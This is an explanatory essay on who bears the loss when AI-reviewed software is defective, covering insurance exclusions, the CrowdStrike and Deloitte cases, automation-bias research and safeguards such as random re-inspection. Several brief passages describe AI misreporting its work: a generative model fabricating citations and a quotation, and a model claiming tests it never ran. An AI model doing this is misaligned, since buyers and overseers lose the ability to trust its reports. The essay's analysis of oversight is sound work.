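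In *Releasing AI-generated software*, a programmer's essay on fully automated development, Seemann (2026) predicts that courts will hold the person who signed off on a release responsible even if AI wrote and checked all the code. This prediction fits the usual division of liability. The contractor promised the retailer a working module, and an AI reviewer's approval does not cancel that promise.

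### Insurance that excludes AI

A contractor may carry errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in professional services. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that these policies are usually "claims-made", meaning they cover claims made during the policy period. Some also exclude work done before a certain date.

Coverage therefore usually depends on the policy in force when the retailer makes its claim. Suppose the contractor has full coverage when it delivers the module in 2026, then renews its policy in 2027 with an exclusion for AI. If the retailer first claims in late 2027, the exclusion may apply.

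Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies starting in January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they might not have paid for a defect such as a double charge anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that include errors and omissions cover. It excludes claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI.

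Under wording that broad, an AI review could itself endanger the coverage. Even if a person wrote the whole module, the insurer could argue that the claim arose partly from the use of AI to check it. The contractor would answer that the AI missed the defect but did not cause it. No court appears to have decided this. Many policies still have no AI exclusion, so a supplier that uses AI may still be insured.

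Halbreich warns that an insurer can treat a company's description of its AI controls in an insurance application as a warranty and deny a claim if the description was wrong. For example, a contractor might state that a person independently reviews all AI-written code. If the only human reviewer is often the developer who started the agent, as in the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the contractor could lose its coverage.

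### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An automated validator had passed the update. The validator used fixed rules rather than AI, but the case shows what can happen when a supplier and its customers rely on a machine's approval.

CrowdStrike explained the failure in a root cause analysis in August 2024. The update used a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The validator checked updates on the assumption that all 21 would be present. Earlier updates had caused no trouble because they accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a specific value there, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike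 listed trust in the validator's checks among its reasons for releasing the update, along with earlier tests and successful releases.

After canceling about 7,000 flights during the 2024 computer outage, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike that October for more than $500 million in losses. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta and Georgia law limited the damages. CrowdStrike's lawyers had earlier put the contractual cap in the single-digit millions of dollars. If that cap applies, Delta will recover less than 2% of its claimed loss.

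In May 2025, a Georgia state judge allowed most of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike to continue (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta can try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, which matters because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence. The judge pointed to Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The ruling did not decide whether the allegation was true or whether the contract's liability cap applied. No later ruling on either question appears to have been published, so it is still unknown who will bear most of Delta's loss.

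The rules on inspection do not fit this case well. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent. If so, Delta had no real opportunity to inspect it. A retailer whose contractor can update the payments module automatically is in the same position after every update, even if it carefully inspected the first version. CrowdStrike blamed the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated systems and refusal of help. A supplier can use this kind of argument to reduce damages even if it caused the original failure.

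A buyer may also have to pay its own customers for a supplier's mistake. CrowdStrike (2025) announced in June 2025 that a federal court had dismissed a suit by airline passengers because a federal airline law overrode their claims. Passengers also sued Delta, and Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that a judge revived some of those claims. Customers who pay twice for the same order will likewise go to the retailer first, since most have never heard of the contractor.

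### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025, the Australian government published a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined a computer system that penalizes people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. After publication, a university researcher noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, in which it disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The firm also agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The government maintained that the report's recommendations had not changed.

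This report shows how defects in bought analysis can surface after a buyer has accepted and published it. It is not an example of false assurance from an AI reviewer, because nobody has reported that one approved it. Anyone who looked up the references could have found these errors, so they were hardly latent. Under a clause like the one in US federal supply contracts, acceptance might therefore have ended the buyer's claim to a refund, unless the mistakes amounted to fraud.

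Deloitte repaid the money by agreement, and no court had to decide what the government should have discovered. A large firm that hopes for more government contracts has a reason to settle, while a small contractor with one customer may not. The refund covered only part of the fee, and did not compensate for the time officials spent on the corrections or for any damage to public trust in the report.

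## Which safeguards make people check again

Damages and refunds rarely cover the whole cost of a defect, so a buyer is usually better off finding it before accepting the work. That is harder if the inspector checks less carefully after reading an AI approval. To reduce this risk, a buyer can change how the inspector works, which deliveries get a full inspection, who runs the AI reviewer and what the supplier promises in the contract.

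### Inspecting before reading the verdict

The retailer's engineer could inspect the payments module before opening the AI report. The engineer would then have to decide where to look, and no part of the code would seem already cleared.

Having reviewers read work separately was valuable long before AI review. Formal software inspections once centered on a meeting, but Votta found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing for it alone, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026).

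The order in which people see information also affects how much an AI sways them. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products, including a camera and garbage bags. They read a product description, then customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in either order. The AI summary changed opinions more when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, so the retailer cannot find out whether the AI report influenced its engineer just by asking.

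The experiment is evidence that order matters. But these shoppers were giving opinions rather than searching for defects, so it doesn't show how many more defects an engineer would find by reading the report last.

An engineer who inspects the work before reading the AI's report may still drop a vague doubt afterward. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 answers from 27 people who learned after answering that an AI disagreed. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. To avoid losing weak doubts, the engineer could write down each one with a test that would settle it, such as "simulate a late reply from the bank", and run the test regardless of the AI's findings.

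Inspecting first also does not stop the report from raising confidence, as happened with the trainee radiologists in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues.

This safeguard takes time, because the engineer cannot use the AI's findings to choose where to start. It also fails if the contractor's email begins "AI-reviewed, no blocking issues". Someone else at the retailer would have to receive the delivery and hold back the report.

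### Questions that force a judgment

Some software features, called cognitive forcing functions, can make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions, about a quarter of them wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

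When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% of the time with a forcing function, and 49% of the time without any AI. The forcing functions therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost by following the AI. The three functions did not clearly differ, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a short wait.

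Forcing made almost no difference over all the questions (57% correct with it, 56% without). These averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, which canceled most of the gain when it was wrong. With a more accurate AI, forcing would prevent fewer errors, so its overall effect could become negative.

The type of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought the "what if" question was more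 helpful. Combining the two questions may have been harmful.

A retailer should therefore not choose its questions based on which ones engineers like, or assume that a longer form is safer. "What does this approval assume about the bank?" could lead the engineer to the double charge, whereas an engineer can answer "Have you reviewed this carefully?" with a simple yes. Even a good question may become routine after fifty deliveries. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, which was too short to test this.

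### Saying what the AI reviewer examined

The words "no blocking issues" do not help the engineer decide what to test. A more useful report would be: "The reviewer read the payment code and tested ordinary purchases. It did not simulate a late reply from the bank or examine the retailer's checkout page." An engineer with one day for testing could then start with the late reply and the checkout page.

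The evidence that a statement of scope makes people check again is indirect. In the experiments with circuit boards and mammograms, people missed more of the defects that the machine had left unmarked, and a statement of scope draws attention to some places where such defects may be. In the screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected more errors when they knew that an AI had gone first, but this told them who had done the first check, not what it had covered.

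A list of examined files can also reassure people too much, because AI reviewers often open the right file and still miss the defect. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment, so the statement of what the reviewer examined should be short and list the unexamined parts first. It should come from the log of what the reviewer opened and ran, because a language model may describe a test it never ran.

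An AI reviewer that never considered late replies will not list them as untested. The retailer can reduce this problem if it writes its own list of risks before delivery, requires an answer on each, and acts on the answers.

### Holding a person responsible

Accountability means a named person expects to have to explain the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation-related errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

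A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students do a simulated combat identification task. They made more errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

Accountability helped trained pilots less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots feel more responsible. The retailer's engineer is also a professional, so adding a signature line to a form may not make them more careful.

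People may also not realize that they are checking less. In Skitka's NASA experiment, participants with the aid reported as much effort as those without it, yet missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce. An engineer who already believes they are checking carefully has no obvious reason to respond to a reminder about responsibility.

Lerner (2003) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes matters worse. The effect may depend largely on what people are accountable for. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people accountable for getting forecasts right were more accurate than people accountable for following a good reasoning process.

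An engineer judged mainly on delivery dates has a reason to accept a module quickly. Holding the engineer accountable for missed defects creates a reason to test it, but only if someone is likely to discover those defects. A defect such as a double charge may take eight months to appear, and by then the engineer may have left.

### Re-inspecting a random sample

The retailer can discover some misses sooner by fully re-inspecting a random sample of approved modules. The second inspector should not see the AI report or the first engineer's conclusion. Because nobody knows in advance which modules will be re-inspected, the first engineer has a reason to inspect all of them carefully. The results also help the retailer estimate its remaining defect rate.

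Suppose a share *p* of approved modules is defective and the second inspector recognizes a share *s* of the defective ones. The chance of finding at least one in *n* re-inspections is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. For a 95% chance,

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*), rounded up.

For low defect rates, this is about 3 divided by *ps*.

| Remaining defect rate | Re-inspections needed if the inspector misses nothing | Re-inspections needed if the inspector misses 34% |
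|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 453 |
| 3% | 99 | 150 |
| 9% | 32 | 49 |
| 12% | 24 | 37 |

The middle column gives the number of modules to sample for a 95% chance of including a defective one. The last column uses the miss rate of people who inspected after the robot in the circuit-board experiment. A second inspector who doesn't see the AI's verdict should miss fewer defects, though a payments module is much harder to inspect than a circuit board.

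A few clean re-inspections prove little. Even with a perfect inspector, a retailer that re-inspects ten modules and finds no defects could easily have a remaining defect rate of 12%. The retailer would need 99 clean results to be confident that the rate is below 3%.

These numbers apply to a long series of deliveries. A single batch needs fewer re-inspections. If 10 of 82 approved modules are defective, re-inspecting 21 gives a 95% chance of including at least one defective module. A retailer that buys only one module cannot use this method, but a software marketplace or an insurer could sample the deliveries of many suppliers and share the results.

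### Inspecting complex deliveries more closely

Yang and colleagues advise teams to match both AI and human review to the complexity of a change. A small change to one kind of file may need only a cheap AI review. A large change, or one that mixes code, tests and settings, needs a stronger model, more effort and careful human review. They also recommend splitting up unrelated changes and reviewing each one separately.

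They base their advice on where review agents failed in their measurements. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the odds of detecting a bug were about 41% lower when their measure of a change's size was one standard deviation higher. Usability problems were also harder for the agents to find, so the researchers suggest telling an agent explicitly which properties matter.

Better instructions can be a cheap first step. For some models, a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings improved detection by several percentage points at similar cost. Teams of agents usually improved it less and cost several times as much. But the prompt made little difference for the strongest model, so a buyer would need to test it again whenever the model changes.

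The size of a change is an imperfect guide to its risk. A one-line change to how long the module waits for the bank could cause thousands of double charges, while a thousand lines of new help text might do little harm. The retailer should also consider how much a defect would cost and whether the change depends on its own systems. It should re-inspect a few deliveries that its rules classify as safe, because otherwise it might not find out if the rules were wrong.

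### Taking the choice of reviewer away from the supplier

Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat once had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. This gave them much the same power over their auditors as a contractor has over its AI reviewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, most of them textile factories.

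Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. This suggests that auditors often skipped measurements. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
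- Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

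If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, these figures imply that about 34% of the readings they approved under the old system were really over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about it.

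A contractor that chooses its own AI reviewer and settings could similarly get a favorable report. The experiment suggests that the retailer should choose and pay for the reviewer, re-inspect some of the approved modules and base part of the contractor's pay on the results. A contractor that expects an honest review might test the module more thoroughly before delivery, just as the plants cut their emissions.

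Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A retailer that chooses the AI reviewer but never re-inspects anything may gain much less. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped.

The comparison has other limits. Many of the auditors could have measured the pollution correctly but had little reason to, whereas an AI reviewer often misses a defect because it cannot recognize it. A different payment arrangement will not change that. The reviewer also doesn't depend on the contractor for business, but its maker may, and could tune the product to raise fewer objections in order to keep customers.

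Pollution is also easier to measure again than software quality. The independent engineers used the same standard methods as the auditors, but a second software inspector might overlook the double charge. The regulator could also order a plant's electricity cut off, a much stronger sanction than a retailer's refusal to rehire a contractor.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that would suit AI reviewers better. An employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The retailer could plant several known defects in copies of the module and run the AI reviewer on them. This would cost little and give a rough false acceptance rate, though only for the kinds of defect the retailer thought to plant.

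### Contract terms that outlast acceptance

The retailer can also give the contractor a reason to check by requiring a warranty that still applies after the retailer accepts the work. For example, the contractor could promise that for 12 months the module will charge each order only once, and that the contractor will repair any breach and pay the resulting refunds. The contract should say that the warranty applies even if the retailer could have found the defect at delivery, and that neither an inspection nor an AI approval cancels it.

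Such wording can replace some of the default rules on acceptance. It can also start the time limit for notice when the retailer actually learns of the defect, which avoids a dispute about what an engineer should have discovered in March. But the warranty protects the retailer only as far as the contractor can pay, and it helps little if the usual liability cap still applies.

The retailer can also withhold part of the price for a period. It then has money it doesn't have to sue for, and the contractor has a reason to return and fix defects. But withholding 10% of a $10,000 price gives the retailer only $1,000. A 90-day period that starts in March also ends long before the bank's servers slow down in November, so the retailer should make the period cover a busy season or simulate one before releasing the money. Small contractors may charge more because they have to wait for payment.

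A disclosure clause can require the contractor to identify the AI reviewer's model, settings and instructions, and the exact version of the module reviewed. The clause should cover every run, including failed ones, and every finding that the contractor dismissed. With this record, the retailer can see whether the contractor repeated the review until it passed, and the engineer can start with the dismissed findings. The retailer also needs to set aside time to read the record.

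These terms help mainly by giving the contractor, which knows the code better, more to lose if it skips the test with a slow bank. They do not by themselves make the retailer's engineer inspect more carefully, and a generous warranty could make the engineer less careful if the retailer thinks the contractor will pay for everything.

### When extra checking costs too much

As AI reviewers improve, human checking may cost more than the defects it prevents. An AI review in the study by Yang and colleagues cost about $3, while a day of an engineer's time can cost several hundred dollars. Even Yang and colleagues, who think a person should make the final decision on important changes, see a case for fully automated review of narrow, low-stakes changes.

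An extra inspection pays for itself if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the remaining defect rate, *s* the share of remaining defects that the inspection finds, *L* the loss avoided for each defect found, and *C* the cost of the inspection, including delays and false alarms. If the left side is smaller than *C*, the case against extra checking is right.

Suppose a day's inspection costs $800, finds 66% of the remaining defects and saves the retailer $40,000 for each defect found. The inspection is worth its cost if more than about 3% of approved modules are defective. If 9% are defective, it prevents an average loss of about $2,400. At 0.2%, the rate implied by the results on short programs with planted bugs, it prevents only about $50.

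The result depends heavily on *s*. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, adding the human reviewers' findings to the best agent's raised the detection rate from 71.9% to 82.1%, so the humans found about 36% of the bugs that the agent missed. At that rate, inspection is worthwhile only if more than about 5.6% of modules are defective. The researchers deliberately took half of the benchmark's bugs from those that human reviewers had caught, so the 36% is not a general measure of human skill.

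Better AI reviewers will probably lower *p*, and they may also lower *s* if the defects they still miss are hard for people to find too. Both changes strengthen the case against routine human inspection. But a better reviewer does not by itself reduce the potential loss, so inspection will stay worthwhile for longer where one defect can affect thousands of customers. The retailer's calculation also leaves out any losses its customers bear.

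To apply the condition, the retailer needs an estimate of *p*, which costs money. If nine modules in a batch of 100 approved ones are defective, 28 re-inspections have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. They would cost about $22,000, far less than the $280,000 loss in the earlier example, where the retailer believed only 2% were defective. If only three were defective, the retailer would need 63 re-inspections costing about $50,000, more than the $40,000 unpriced loss in that case. The re-inspections would also prevent some losses, but a marketplace could measure such a low rate at a much lower cost per buyer by spreading the cost over thousands of deliveries.
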